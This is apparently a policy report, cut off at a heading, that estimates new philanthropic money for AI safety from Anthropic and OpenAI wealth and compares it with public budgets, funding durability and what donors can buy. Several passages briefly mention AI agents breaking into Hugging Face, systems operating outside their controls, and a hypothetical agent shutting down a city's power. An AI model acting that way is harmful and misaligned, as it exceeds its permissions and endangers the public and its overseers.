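| Co-founders' pledges | $162bn | 50% × 3% × 5% = $122m | 70% × 5% × 15% = $851m | 90% × 10% × 30% = $4,374m |
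| OpenAI Foundation | $167bn | 100% × 1% × 2% = $33m | 100% × 3% × 10% = $501m | 100% × 10% × 25% = $4,175m |
| **New money for outside AI safety work** | $527bn | **$0.5bn** | **$3.1bn** | **$16.4bn** |
| New money for all causes | $527bn | $8.5bn | $21.8bn | $59.7bn |
| In-house safety work | separate | not counted | not counted | not counted |

The low case follows Geneva Global's view. It assumes a 50% chance that the co-founders give and a 3% annual payout rate, so their expected giving is 1.5% of the pledged shares a year. Since the pledge covers 80% of their holdings, this equals 1.2% of their total stake in Anthropic. The low case also assumes that the OpenAI Foundation continues at about its present pace.

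The high case uses Ransohoff's 10% payout rate for every pool except the employees' shares, which pay out at 20%, the lower end of the average range for donor-advised funds. It also assumes that employees give 40% to AI safety, the same share as Coefficient Giving. A 25% safety share for the OpenAI Foundation would mean that a third of its money went to AI resilience and three-quarters of those grants dealt with severe harm.

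The middle case relies on judgement, and readers who disagree can change any number in it. For example, raising the co-founders' safety share from 15% to 30% would add $851 million.

For comparison, the funders in the mid-2026 bulletin gave less than $570 million to AI safety in 2025. If existing donors kept giving as much as before, the low case would roughly double that, and the middle case would multiply it by more than six. Even the low case would be a big change for a small field, though it is only 0.1% of the $527 billion.

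The high case is about 30 times the low one. Most of that gap comes from how readily the owners give and how fast they spend, which changes the total for all causes by a factor of seven. The rest comes from the share going to safety, which rises from about 6% to 27%, a factor of just over four.

The employees' shares are the smallest pool in the table, but they supply more than half of the safety money in the middle case. Anthropic's fund is slightly larger and supplies less than 1%. To estimate how much money is coming, donors and legislators would learn more from what a few thousand employees do with their accounts after the spring of 2027 than from announcements about the big pools.

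In-house safety work has its own line because developers pay for it from company budgets, so the formula doesn't apply. This work may make models much safer, and a developer's researchers can work with unreleased models that outsiders may never see. But this estimate is meant to show how much money will be available to people outside the developers, and adding in-house work to the other lines would obscure that.

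### How fast the field can use the money

The formula treats every dollar that donors want to spend as usable. Kumar Garg, whose organisation Renaissance Philanthropy matches donors with scientific projects, told the Associated Press that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard" and doesn't happen automatically. Ransohoff says that spending $50 billion a year would mean fully funding 5,000 organisations the size of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank with a budget of about $10 million, and that there are nowhere near that many excellent organisations.

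The shortage is worse in AI safety than in some other causes. GiveDirectly can grow by sending cash to more poor households, and it is preparing for the boom partly by securing more of the $15 mobile phones that recipients need. AI safety groups can't find more experienced researchers so easily, and they compete for them with AI developers, who can offer shares as well as salaries.

Redwood Research, a nonprofit that OpenAI brought in to help investigate how its AI agents broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, Stan reports. Distributing the $3.1 billion in the middle case would take 86 grants of that size every year, and the high case would take more than 450.

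Somebody also has to choose the recipients. Coefficient Giving has supplied most of the field's money, so it has much of the experience in judging AI safety proposals. Berger has said that Coefficient Giving may grow a lot but that there is plenty of room for others. The OpenAI Foundation was still recruiting in August. New donors could quickly hand their money to existing advisers, but then the same few people would make even more of the decisions. If new donors build their own teams instead, their first large grants may take another year or two.

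Some organisations will also turn money down. METR, one of the best-known outside testers, told Transformer that it doesn't accept donations from AI companies, their executives or people it works with directly on major decisions about risk. It therefore won't take money directly from the co-founders' $162 billion.

The forum contributor who expected AI safety nonprofits to receive about $1.6 billion in 2026 also assumed that their spending could grow by 60% a year, which is fast enough to take a group from 50 staff to 128 in two years. Those figures imply a rough ceiling of $4.1 billion on what the whole field could use in 2028. If existing donors kept giving $0.6 billion, there would be room for about $3.5 billion of new money, just enough for the middle case. The field could not absorb all the money in the high case until about 2031. If existing donors already supply the full $1.6 billion,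 there would be room for only $2.5 billion, and some of the money in the middle case would also have to wait.

Buying computing power could increase how much the field can spend each year, since a small team can use far more of it without hiring anyone. Outside researchers could run larger experiments and more AI agents, though they would still need people to decide which experiments were worth running and to check the results.

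Money above the ceiling could sit in donor-advised funds until better projects came along, or go to causes that are more ready to use it. It could also pay for weak projects, which would raise total spending without doing much for safety.

Because of the lock-up, most of this money will arrive after next year's budget decisions. If the employees give half as much in 2027 as in a normal year and the co-founders give nothing, the middle case falls from $3.1 billion to about $1.4 billion. More than a third of the $1.4 billion depends on the OpenAI Foundation tripling its current rate of spending and putting a tenth of that spending into outside safety work.

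## Counting the public money and comparing the two

Governments spend so little on AI safety that a report can list nearly all of it. Deciding what belongs on the list is harder, because most of what ministers call AI spending pays for computers, training and support for industry. To match the private estimate, the public count should cover only research, testing, policy and oversight aimed at severe harm from advanced AI.

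### What Britain spends

The UK AI Security Institute has the largest budget of any AI safety institute. It tests the most powerful models before release and researches how to make them safer. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which runs it, allotted it £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the next four financial years (DSIT, 2025). The department described the £60 million, a 9% cut before inflation, as enough to maintain current operations. In the same plans, it allotted the national weather service £327 million for 2026/27.

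In October 2026 the Chancellor, John Healey, announced another £120 million for the institute. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) gives no yearly breakdown, but if the institute spends the money evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, its budget will rise to £100 million a year. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converts the £120 million to $161 million. At that rate the institute has about $80 million this year and would have about $134 million a year from 2027.

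The £120 million was part of a package of more than £700 million for AI safety and British technology firms, as Koopman (2026), in *Budget 2026*, reported. The package also includes £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will detect and respond to AI systems that operate outside their intended controls. That clearly counts as AI safety work. Other items are harder to classify:

- £165 million for biosecurity, including a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats
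- £70 million for a centre that will look for weaknesses in critical infrastructure
- £60 million for AI-assisted cyber defence
- £24 million for cyber security in hospitals, schools and other public services

These would help if someone made a pathogen or attacked a hospital's computers, whether or not they used AI. A strict count includes only the institute and the new unit, which together get £160 million, less than a quarter of the package. A loose count that adds the four other items comes to £479 million, three times as much.

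Earlier British announcements need the same care. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reports £2 billion for the government's AI action plan, including £240 million for the institute. That £240 million is the same money as the four years at £60 million. Much of the rest pays for a twentyfold increase in public computing for researchers and for a Sovereign AI Unit to back British companies. UK Research and Innovation, the main public funder of research, has committed £1.6 billion to AI over four years. It has supported a system that detects faults on the railways, according to the UK government's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science*. Such work may be worth funding, but it isn't meant to prevent severe harm from advanced AI.

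The count should include Safeguarded AI, a British programme that funds research into mathematical guarantees that an AI system will behave safely. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that backs risky science, has put £59 million into it. Spread over four years, that is about £15 million, or $20 million, a year. ARIA's whole budget is £220 million this year, so counting all of it would overstate the agency's safety spending about fifteenfold.

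### What the United States and others spend

The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Congress gave it up to $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a June presentation by NIST budget officials, puts the current figure at $11 million. The Institute for Progress (IFP) gives an operating budget of $15 million and argues that this is too little for the tasks the Trump administration has assigned to CAISI. The higher figure may include money from elsewhere in NIST, which received $55 million in total for AI research and measurement. On any of these figures, the United States, home to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind's parent company, spends less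 than a fifth as much on CAISI as Britain spends on its institute.

The other institutes are smaller than Britain's. Canada launched its institute with C$50 million over five years, or about $7 million a year. Singapore's grew out of a research centre that the government set up with S$50 million, or about $8 million a year if spread over five years. Japan and South Korea placed their institutes inside larger technology agencies, and each began with a few dozen people. A team of 40 at $250,000 a person, including computing, would cost $10 million a year, which is a reasonable allowance for each.

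The EU AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, also promotes AI, so only some of its staff work on safety. In 2025 it sought contractors to help assess severe risks from general-purpose models, with a budget of about €9 million over several years. An estimate of $10 million a year for its safety work could easily be off by half.

| Body or programme | Yearly spending | Basis |
|---|---|---|
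| UK AI Security Institute | $80m | Official plan for 2026/27, before the extra £120m |
| ARIA's Safeguarded AI | $20m | £59m spread over four years |
| US CAISI | $10m | Appropriation for fiscal 2026 |
| EU AI Office, safety work only | $10m | Rough allowance |
| Japan's and South Korea's institutes | $20m | Rough allowance of $10m each |
| Singapore's institute | $8m | S$50m spread over five years |
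| Canada's institute | $7m | C$50m spread over five years |
| **Total** | **$155m** | |

Britain supplies almost two-thirds of the total. The allowances for the EU, Japan and South Korea are the least reliable numbers in the table, but doubling all of them would add only $30 million.

The table leaves out American research grants. The National Science Foundation's $10.9 million safety programme was partly privately funded, and would add only a few million dollars a year. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, also studies how to protect military AI systems from attack. Some of that work could help with AI safety in general, though its main purpose is to make weapons and other defence systems reliable. The true public total is therefore higher than $155 million, perhaps by tens of millions of dollars. The table also leaves out Chinese public funding and AI safety research that universities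 do with ordinary science grants.

Before Anthropic's stock market listing, private donors were already giving much more to AI safety than governments. The funders in the mid-2026 grant digest gave nearly $570 million in 2025, 3.7 times the public total. Coefficient Giving alone gave more than twice as much as all these governments now spend in a year.

### Larger budgets in plans and bills

American officials and legislators broadly agree that CAISI needs more money. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a House hearing in January that the centre "can certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026). The administration has asked Congress to raise CAISI's budget to $28 million for fiscal 2027. According to Gates and Szakal, the centre would use the money to test commercial AI for cyber, chemical and biological threats and examine leading Chinese models. It would also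 promote the worldwide adoption of American AI, so not all of the increase would go to safety.

A bill that the House science committee approved unanimously in June would authorise $20 million a year for the centre from 2027 to 2032. Its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, called that "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it. According to Roll Call, he acknowledged that nobody can yet know how much the centre needs. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft, would also authorise $100 million a year, but only for three years. An authorisation only permits Congress to spend money. Congress must still appropriate it, usually one year at a time, so Tech Jack Solutions, which writes for corporate compliance teams, overstates the draft's provision by describing it as a funded mandate.

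Even the $28 million is uncertain, because the administration's requests for science have been a poor guide to what Congress does. For fiscal 2026, the administration asked for about $833 million for NIST, and Congress provided about $1.85 billion, according to ASME's *Trump Administration FY 2027 Budget Request Reiterates Proposals for Research Cuts*. Much of that gap has little to do with research priorities, since about $663 million went to local projects that members of Congress chose. Without those projects, NIST still received 42% more than the administration requested.

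NIST's laboratories may lose funding in 2027. The administration wants to cut their budget from $844 million to $729 million, and House appropriators proposed slightly less than that. CAISI would then have to grow while the laboratories around it were cut.

Public spending on AI safety would reach about $317 million a year, double today's total, if Congress gave CAISI the full $100 million and Britain spread the money for its institute and its new agentic security unit over three years. This assumes no change in the other countries or at ARIA. Most of the increase would come from the American proposal, which has not become law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of those bills had reached the House floor by September 17.

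### What a full-sized regulator might cost

The institutes' budgets are a poor guide to the cost of regulation because most institutes only test models and do research. Congress now has three serious proposals for something larger. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that evaluates advanced models and can block dangerous ones. This regulator would need lawyers and inspectors as well as testers, and it would have to defend its decisions in court.

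The budgets of existing American regulators of dangerous technology suggest a range of possible costs. In recent years, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has spent about $1 billion a year. The safety arm of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft and inspects airlines, has spent about $1.8 billion a year, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about $7 billion.

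The FDA is probably too big to be a good model. It oversees thousands of companies and regulates much of the food supply, drugs, medical devices and tobacco. The NRC is a closer match because it supervises a small number of operators whose worst accidents could be catastrophic. It oversees about 94 power reactors, so its budget comes to roughly $10 million per reactor, although some of that money goes to regulating hospitals and other users of radioactive material.

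At $10 million per company, a regulator of ten frontier developers would cost only $100 million a year, the same as Obernolte's proposal for CAISI. But a reactor may run for decades with the same basic design, while developers release new models every few months and use others only internally. An AI regulator would also need a lot of computing power and staff whom developers want to hire. It might need $100 million per company, or $1 billion in total, the same as the NRC. This is a guess, and a total of $300 million or $2 billion would also be defensible.

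Taxpayers fund only part of these agencies' budgets. The NRC recovers nearly all of its budget from the companies it licenses, and the FDA gets almost half of its money from industry fees. A $1 billion AI regulator might therefore need less than $1 billion in taxes.

### The break-even share

The break-even share is the fraction of yearly charitable giving that would have to go to AI safety to equal a given public budget:

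break-even share = yearly public budget ÷ yearly giving to all causes

In the middle case, donors with new AI wealth would give $21.8 billion a year to all causes around 2028. They would match today's public spending on AI safety, $155 million, by giving 0.7% of that total to AI safety. To match the budget of a regulator the size of the NRC, they would have to give 4.6%.

| Public budget to match | Yearly cost | Low case ($8.5bn a year) | Middle case ($21.8bn) | High case ($59.7bn) |
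|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's institutes and ARIA's programme | $155m | 1.8% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Planned and proposed budgets | $317m | 3.7% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Regulator the size of the NRC | $1bn | 12% | 4.6% | 1.7% |
| Regulator the size of the FAA's safety arm | $1.8bn | 21% | 8.3% | 3.0% |
| Regulator the size of the FDA | $7bn | 82% | 32% | 12% |
| *Safety share expected in each case* | | *6%* | *14%* | *27%* |

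Donors reach the break-even point wherever the expected share in the last row is higher than the required share. Even in the low case, they would give AI safety more than three times as much as governments now do. They would also exceed the planned and proposed budgets in all three cases.

Whether the new money could match a full-sized regulator's budget depends on how donors behave. In the low case, donors would give 6% to AI safety, but matching the NRC's budget would take 12%. In the middle case, they could match the NRC or the FAA's safety arm, but not the FDA. They could match all three only in the high case.

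Private money is far larger than public money mainly because governments have spent so little, and this would be true even if the new donors gave slowly and mostly to other causes. Claiming that private money could equal the cost of proper regulation requires much stronger assumptions about what a few thousand shareholders and two boards will do.

Matching a regulator's budget would also use up money that donors want to spend on other safety work. In the middle case, $1 billion is about a third of the new safety money, which would leave $2.1 billion for research and other work. If the United States, the EU and Britain each built a regulator of that size, the three would cost $3 billion a year, nearly all of the new safety money. In 2027, the lock-up would limit new safety money to $1.4 billion, and one $1 billion regulator would take more than 70% of it.

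The calculation compares only sums of money, and leaves out the legal powers that donors cannot buy.

### Why a public dollar and a private dollar buy different things

Pay is the most obvious difference. Most US federal employees cannot earn much more than $200,000 a year in salary, while AI companies can offer experienced researchers several times that, partly in shares. Suppose a public institute spends $300,000 per researcher, including overheads, and a private laboratory spends $1 million. With $30 million, the institute can employ 100 people and the laboratory 30. The public money goes further if good researchers will accept the lower salary, as some do out of a sense of duty or interest in the work. But if the few people who can do a particular job all want $1 million, the institute may not be able to hire any of them.

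More money doesn't always let a public body hire more people. The House bill would limit how many "critical technical experts" CAISI could employ. Obernolte proposed removing the cap, but withdrew that amendment too. A nonprofit with a large donation has no such limit, although it faces the same shortage of experienced researchers.

Governments also have information that donors cannot buy. Britain's security minister said that industry cannot replicate the state's classified intelligence (UK government, *Security Minister's speech to CYBERUK 2026*, 2026). A tester who knows which weaknesses hostile states are trying to exploit can check whether a new model would help them do so. The same applies to biological weapons, where the most useful test questions may be too dangerous to share with a charity. The minister added that government cannot replicate industry's speed and engineering talent.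 Ministers have an interest in stressing what only the state can do, but the claim about classified intelligence is hard to dispute.

The cost of computing is harder to compare because public researchers often use machines funded from another budget, so their own budgets show only part of what their work costs. The British government launched one such machine, the Isambard-AI supercomputer at the University of Bristol, in July 2025, according to DSIT. The United States has a smaller pilot programme, the National AI Research Resource, which gives academics access to computing and data. Private groups usually have to rent computing at market prices or ask a developer for free access.

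Free access to AI models is also hard to value. OpenAI and Anthropic have offered Britain's new biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million in credits to use their models, twice the £100 million the government is putting in. If the companies value the credits at their normal prices, providing them probably costs much less than £200 million. The credits are still useful to the laboratory, but it can't pay salaries with them and can spend them only on those two companies' models.

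These differences don't all favour one side. A million dollars might achieve more from a donor if it funds an unusual research idea that needs three people to start next month, but more at a public institute if the work requires security clearance or a supercomputer that the state has already paid for. So $1 billion of donations is not a replacement for $1 billion of public spending, even where donors can afford the whole sum.

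### Comparisons that mislead

The most common mistake is to compare a stock of wealth with a yearly budget. The four pools of AI wealth are worth $527 billion, which is 3,400 times the $155 million that governments spend each year. But in the middle case, only $3.1 billion of that wealth reaches external AI safety work in a typical year, or 20 times the public figure. In 2027 the ratio would be about nine, and in the low case it would be between three and four. Donors still give more than governments spend, but telling a legislator that they give "thousands of times" more would be badly misleading.

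Government announcements can lead to a similar mistake because they often give totals for several years. Britain's £240 million covers four years, so the British institute's yearly budget is only a fifth of Coefficient Giving's $400 million in 2025. Someone who compared the two figures directly would conclude that they were fairly close.

It is just as easy to mistake private money for public money. The institute's Alignment Project, which pays for alignment research by outsiders, has more than £27 million. OpenAI provided £5.6 million of this, and Microsoft and others also contributed, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Adding the whole £27 million to Britain's public spending would be wrong because it includes the companies' money, and some of the rest may come from the institute's existing budget.

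Differences in geographic coverage also distort the comparison, because the private estimate includes donations to groups anywhere in the world, while a legislator controls one country's budget. American donors could give generously and still leave Canada or Japan with little expertise of its own. A government that needs to advise its own hospitals and power companies can't assume a nonprofit in San Francisco will do it.

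Finally, donors could match CAISI's $10 million budget many times over, but that budget doesn't show how much public funding is needed. IFP considers it too small even for CAISI's current duties, which do not include licensing models or punishing companies.

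## Checking which source lasts: share prices, revocable pledges and annual budgets

Comparing budgets for a single year doesn't show how long the funding will last. When governments took over public libraries or disease control, they usually kept paying for decades. Donors who want to replace the state would have to do the same.

### Money that rises and falls with AI shares

Most big foundations spread their money across many investments, but the new AI donors hold most of theirs in the companies whose models are studied by outside safety groups. In the middle case, Anthropic shares supply $2.6 billion of the $3.1 billion in new safety money each year. Even if existing donors kept giving about $0.6 billion a year, those shares would provide around 70% of all private funding for outside AI safety work.

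Anthropic's share price has already moved a lot. Five days after the listing, the shares fell below their offer price, which BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic breaks below US$83 IPO price as debut rally unravels* (2026) called a striking reversal. Inquisitr's *Anthropic shares drop below $83 IPO price in 13% sell-off* (2026) found no clear cause. The shares touched $73.85 that week, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026), and have since traded as high as $123.20. The middle case yields $2.1 billion a year at the lowest of these prices and $3.2 billion at the highest, even though the donors' intentions are the same.

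Larger falls are possible. Terrats (2026) reports in *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?* that 11 of the 15 biggest US stock market listings since 2006 were below their offer price a year later. Terrats, whose company builds on Anthropic's models, is optimistic about the shares but adds that nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue comes from two customers. Shares in Meta, the source of Dustin Moskovitz's fortune, lost about three-quarters of their value between September 2021 and November 2022, then more than recovered.

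The table shows the middle case after a 70% fall in share prices, which would take Anthropic from $120 a share to $36. The last column also includes the assumption that owners would give half as fast because they feel poorer.

| Pool | Middle case | Anthropic down 70% | Anthropic and OpenAI down 70% | Both down 70%, giving at half speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | $24m | $7m | $7m | $4m |
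| Employees' pledges and company match | $1,728m | $518m | $518m | $259m |
| Co-founders' pledges | $851m | $255m | $255m | $128m |
| OpenAI Foundation | $501m | $501m | $150m | $75m |
| **New safety money per year** | **$3.1bn** | **$1.3bn** | **$0.9bn** | **$0.5bn** |

Even in the last column, donors would give three times as much as governments now spend on AI safety, so a crash alone would not bring donations below current public funding. But once both companies' shares had fallen, new donations would no longer match the $1 billion budget of a regulator the size of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

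Suppose safety groups had grown to spend the whole $3.7 billion that old and new donors provide in the middle case. If both companies' shares then fell by 70%, the groups' income would drop by 59%, to about $1.5 billion, and they would have to lay off many of the researchers they had just trained. This assumes that the older donors give as much as before, although Moskovitz and Cari Tuna's charitable funds also include Anthropic shares.

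The values of Anthropic and OpenAI need not move together. IBTimes' *Anthropic Is Riding High On Wall Street After its IPO* (2026) reported that Anthropic's shares rose in early December while OpenAI's revenue was stalling. OpenAI has cut the valuation it is seeking from private investors to $1.25 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026), though that is still well above the $852 billion implied in June. If customers only switch from one developer to the other, the wealth from one may grow as the wealth from the other shrinks, but both will shrink if investors lose faith in AI generally.

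### When safety work would need the money most

Stan argues that outside scrutiny of AI now depends on the valuations of AI companies. Whether that is bad depends on why the valuations change.

If AI improves very quickly, the developers will probably earn more and the dangers will probably grow. Donors who hold AI shares will then have more to spend when safety work matters most. Some philanthropists call this mission hedging, and it is a good reason for donors to keep some of their shares. If progress stalls instead, the shares will fall, but safety work will also need less money.

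After a serious accident, such as an AI agent shutting down a city's power supply, investors would expect lawsuits and strict new rules, and would sell shares in the developer responsible. Governments would want outside investigators within days, just as the donors who might pay for them were losing money. A price war with cheap open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, might also wipe out the leading developers' profits without making advanced AI any less dangerous.

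Public budgets often rise after a disaster. Congress created the Transportation Security Administration about ten weeks after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Public money is therefore a useful complement to AI shares after an AI accident, although new agencies need time to hire people and a large enough market crash would also reduce tax revenue.

### The FTX Future Fund

AI safety groups have already suddenly lost a major donor. Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was the main funder of the Future Fund. The fund launched in February 2022 to support work on humanity's long-term prospects, and it planned to give at least $100 million in its first year and possibly as much as $1 billion, according to Fortune (2022).

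The Future Fund gave more than 100 people their own budgets for making grants and usually approved their choices within 72 hours. By June it had made 262 grants and investments worth $132 million, of which about $20 million went to AI, $30 million to biological risks and recovery from catastrophes, and $34 million to effective altruism groups. Its AI safety grants reached roughly $32 million by August. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) spent about $46 million on AI safety in all of 2023, so the Future Fund had become one of the field's largest funders within six months. By September 1, its awards totaled $160 million.

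FTX filed for bankruptcy on November 11. According to the American Bankruptcy Institute, the fund's staff announced their resignations the same day and said they would probably be unable to honour their commitments. Prosecutors accused Bankman-Fried of taking billions of dollars from customers to cover losses at his hedge fund, and a jury convicted him of fraud a year later.

Some grantees never received what the Future Fund had promised them, and others had already hired staff or left jobs. At least 20 researchers at leading universities had won grants of more than $100,000 each. ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, also learned that the payments it expected in 2023 and 2024 from the Bankman-Fried family's separate foundation were on hold.

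Recipients also risked losing money they had already received. A bankrupt company's administrators can sue to recover some of the payments it made before it failed, and many recipients felt the money belonged to FTX's customers. Effective Ventures, which housed several effective altruism projects, paid the administrators $26,786,503, equal to everything it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. Stanford University agreed to return the gifts it had received, about $5.5 million according to Fortune (2023).

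*Funding from FTX* (2022) explains why the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small nonprofit, set aside its $1.25 million grant to return it. ARC called this an easy decision because it had spent little of the money and other supporters would fill the gap. Groups that had spent the money, or had only one donor, could not do the same.

Open Philanthropy replaced part of the lost funding. It invited applications from stranded grantees in its own areas, including AI risk, but warned that it was raising its standards and might reject a sizeable fraction of the applications. It later recorded $753,162 in grants to help individuals change career plans, and listed its support for organisations separately. Open Philanthropy planned to raise its giving across all causes by $50 million in 2023, much less than the $160 million the Future Fund had awarded in about six months. In September 2023, two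 smaller funds that support AI safety and effective altruism projects were still short by a combined total of about $1 million a month.

Fraud caused this collapse, and nothing suggests that Anthropic's donors are giving away stolen money. An ordinary fall in Anthropic's share price would not require charities to return gifts. But the field had built its plans on one person's fortune, most of it in one business, and it is about to do something similar on a much larger scale. In 2022 the field also had another big funder, which was much larger than the Future Fund. No donor outside the AI companies could now make up for the loss of $2.6 billion a year.

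### How quickly public programmes change

Governments have also changed direction quickly. In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, told it to focus on threats such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and dropped bias and freedom of speech from its remit. That June the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the American AI Safety Institute into CAISI, less than two years after the Biden administration had announced it. CAISI kept working on national security risks, but Lutnick also asked it to help protect American companies from burdensome foreign rules.

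Neither change ended government testing for severe harm. Britain has since promised its institute more money, and the administration that renamed CAISI has asked Congress to increase the center's budget. Researchers at both have had to adapt more to new priorities than to a lack of funds.

British spending on AI computing has been less steady. In August 2024 a new government shelved an £800 million supercomputer in Edinburgh that its predecessor had announced ten months earlier. It revived the project in June 2025 with up to £750 million.

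The dismantling of the US Agency for International Development (USAID) shows how badly a public programme can fail. USAID dated from 1961 and managed around $40 billion a year. The Trump administration froze most foreign aid in January 2025, and by March it had cancelled 83% of the agency's programmes. On July 1 the State Department took over what was left. This happened even though Congress had already provided the money and written the agency into law. CAISI has less protection, because a commerce secretary created it in its present form without a new law.

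USAID spent most of its money abroad, which made it an easier target than an agency that protects Americans from cyberattacks. Still, anyone who favors a handoff to public funding because it is permanent has to explain why an AI safety institute would be more secure than a 64-year-old agency with thousands of staff. Public funding mostly fails because of elections, while private funding mostly fails because markets fall or donors change their minds, so a field with both is less likely to lose all its funding at once.

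### Whether private giving makes legislators spend less

Donations could also reduce public funding. In the simplest theory of crowding out, everyone cares only about total spending. If a country wants $100 million of AI safety work and a donor provides $40 million, the government pays only the remaining $60 million, so the gift saves taxpayers $40 million but pays for no extra safety work. In the same theory, donors also give less when the government steps in.

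Most research is about that reverse case. Dokko (2007), in *Does the NEA Crowd Out Private Charitable Contributions to the Arts?*, studied a large 1990s cut to the National Endowment for the Arts, the US government's arts funder. Private gifts to arts organisations rose by 60 cents to a dollar for every dollar cut.

Simple comparisons of grants and donations can miss such effects. In *Do Government Grants to Charities Crowd Private Donations Out or In?*, Andreoni gives the example of a natural disaster. Governments and donors both give more to the Red Cross, which makes it look as if public grants attract donations. The economist Abigail Payne tried to correct for this and found that a dollar of government grants reduced donations by about 50 cents. Andreoni and Payne later attributed most of the fall to charities putting less effort into fundraising once they had a grant.

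The wider literature is mixed on whether government funding crowds out private donations. In *Government support and charitable donations*, De Wit and Bekkers pooled earlier studies and found crowding out in about two-thirds of the estimates. In experiments, where participants typically divide small sums of money, a dollar of public support reduced donations by 64 cents on average. In studies of real-world data, it raised them by 6 cents. The updated review *Does government spending crowd out voluntary labor and donations?* finds little evidence of crowding out. A legislator therefore has no strong reason to fear that funding AI safety would drive donors away.

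Far fewer economists have asked whether donations displace public money. Heutel (2012), in *Crowding Out and Crowding In of Private Donations and Government Grants*, followed a large group of American nonprofits through their tax returns and found no evidence that donations affected government grants. Estimates in an earlier version of the paper suggested that donations did displace grants, but were too imprecise to rule out no effect. Government grants did seem to attract donations, especially to younger charities, perhaps because donors take a grant as a sign that a little-known group is competent. Many AI safety groups are young, so public funding might help them raise private money.

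This is reassuring about ordinary giving, but Heutel adds that displacement may matter when a donor or foundation makes a very large gift. In the middle case, new AI donors would give 20 times what governments spend on AI safety. Heutel also studied grants to charities, whereas most public money for AI safety goes to government institutes. A minister may react differently when deciding whether to expand a state laboratory that philanthropists seem willing to replace.

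There is no clear sign yet that private giving has led governments to spend less. The American and British increases came after donors had become the field's main funders, and the £120 million for Britain's institute came in the same month Anthropic announced its fund. It is hard to find a legislator who has cited AI donors as a reason to spend less. But most of the new money hasn't arrived, and officials rarely publish the increases they decided not to request. The colonial government in British Guiana held back its own spending after it had seen what the Rockefeller money did. The budgets for 2028 will be a better test, because by then legislators will have seen what Anthropic's employees actually give.

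### How to make each source last longer

Donors can protect a safety budget by selling shares soon after the lock-up ends. Suppose a donor-advised fund holds $1 billion of Anthropic shares and moves half into government bonds. If the shares then fall by 70%, the fund has $650 million instead of $300 million. If they double, it has $1.5 billion instead of $2 billion. Selling also gives up part of the mission hedge, and heavy selling would lower the share price.

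FTX's administrators sold Anthropic shares for more than $880 million in March 2024, according to Fortune (2025). The sale helped them repay customers, who needed the cash, but the shares would be worth many times as much today. Like those customers, charities that pay salaries every month can't wait years for the best price.

An endowment would last longer. At a 5% payout rate, it would take $20 billion to provide $1 billion a year indefinitely. That is about a fifth of Anthropic employees' pledges and the company's match combined. A reserve spent down over ten years would need only about $10 billion to provide the same amount each year, and less if it earned interest. Donors who expect the most dangerous period to come within a decade should prefer the reserve, since an endowment would leave most of its money unspent during those years. If the danger comes later than they expect, the reserve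 will run out too soon.

Legislators can commit money for several years at a time. Britain's four-year plan for its institute let managers offer longer contracts, but it fixed the budget at a flat level, which inflation would erode. Longer commitments also make it harder to move money when risks change, which in AI can happen within months. Legislators can also reverse these commitments. Congress used to fund the Corporation for Public Broadcasting two years in advance, but in July 2025 it took back $1.1 billion it had already approved. A compulsory charge on the industry could be steadier, though legislators could repeal that too.

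Research groups can also protect themselves by finding several unrelated funders and keeping cash in reserve. A group that spends $10 million a year would need to raise another $15 million to survive 18 months without new grants. Donors who want quick results may dislike that money sitting in a bank, and small groups would have to spend more time writing applications.

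## Sorting the work: what money can buy and what needs the law

Even a donor with unlimited money could not buy some AI safety work. The work falls into three groups: tasks that can go ahead without a frontier developer's cooperation, tasks that stop if the developer refuses to cooperate, and tasks that need a government whether or not the developer cooperates.

| Task | Can a rich private funder do it? | What limits the funder |
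|---|---|---|
| Technical research | Yes | Experienced researchers are scarce |
| Training people | Yes | Training takes years |
| Evaluating released models | Mostly | The developer can close a tester's account |
| Testing unreleased models | Only with the developer's consent | Nobody else has the model |
| Investigating incidents | Only with consent, beyond what the victim can see | The developer holds the logs |
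| Setting binding standards | No | Donors can draft a standard but can't make anyone obey it |
| Stopping a release | No, unless the funder controls the developer | Needs legal authority |
| Fining a developer | No | Needs legal authority |
| Agreements between states | No | Donors can pay for talks, but only states can sign |

### Work that money can buy

Donors can pay for most technical research without a developer's permission. Anyone with enough computing power can download an open-weight model, examine its internal workings and retrain it. The best open-weight models are only months behind the leading closed ones, but a safety method that works on them may fail on newer models, so a developer's help is still valuable.

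Training people requires even less permission. MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with experienced alignment researchers, has run largely on donations. A government could pay for the same places, but its only special advantage would be that it can give the trainees visas.

Testers can buy access to a released model like any other customer, but the developer can close their accounts, and its terms may forbid attempts to get around its safeguards. In 2024 more than 350 people signed an open letter asking AI companies not to punish testing done in good faith. Testers with ordinary accounts also can't see what a model can do with its safeguards off, which is what someone testing its hacking skills most wants to know.

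### What a developer's consent looks like

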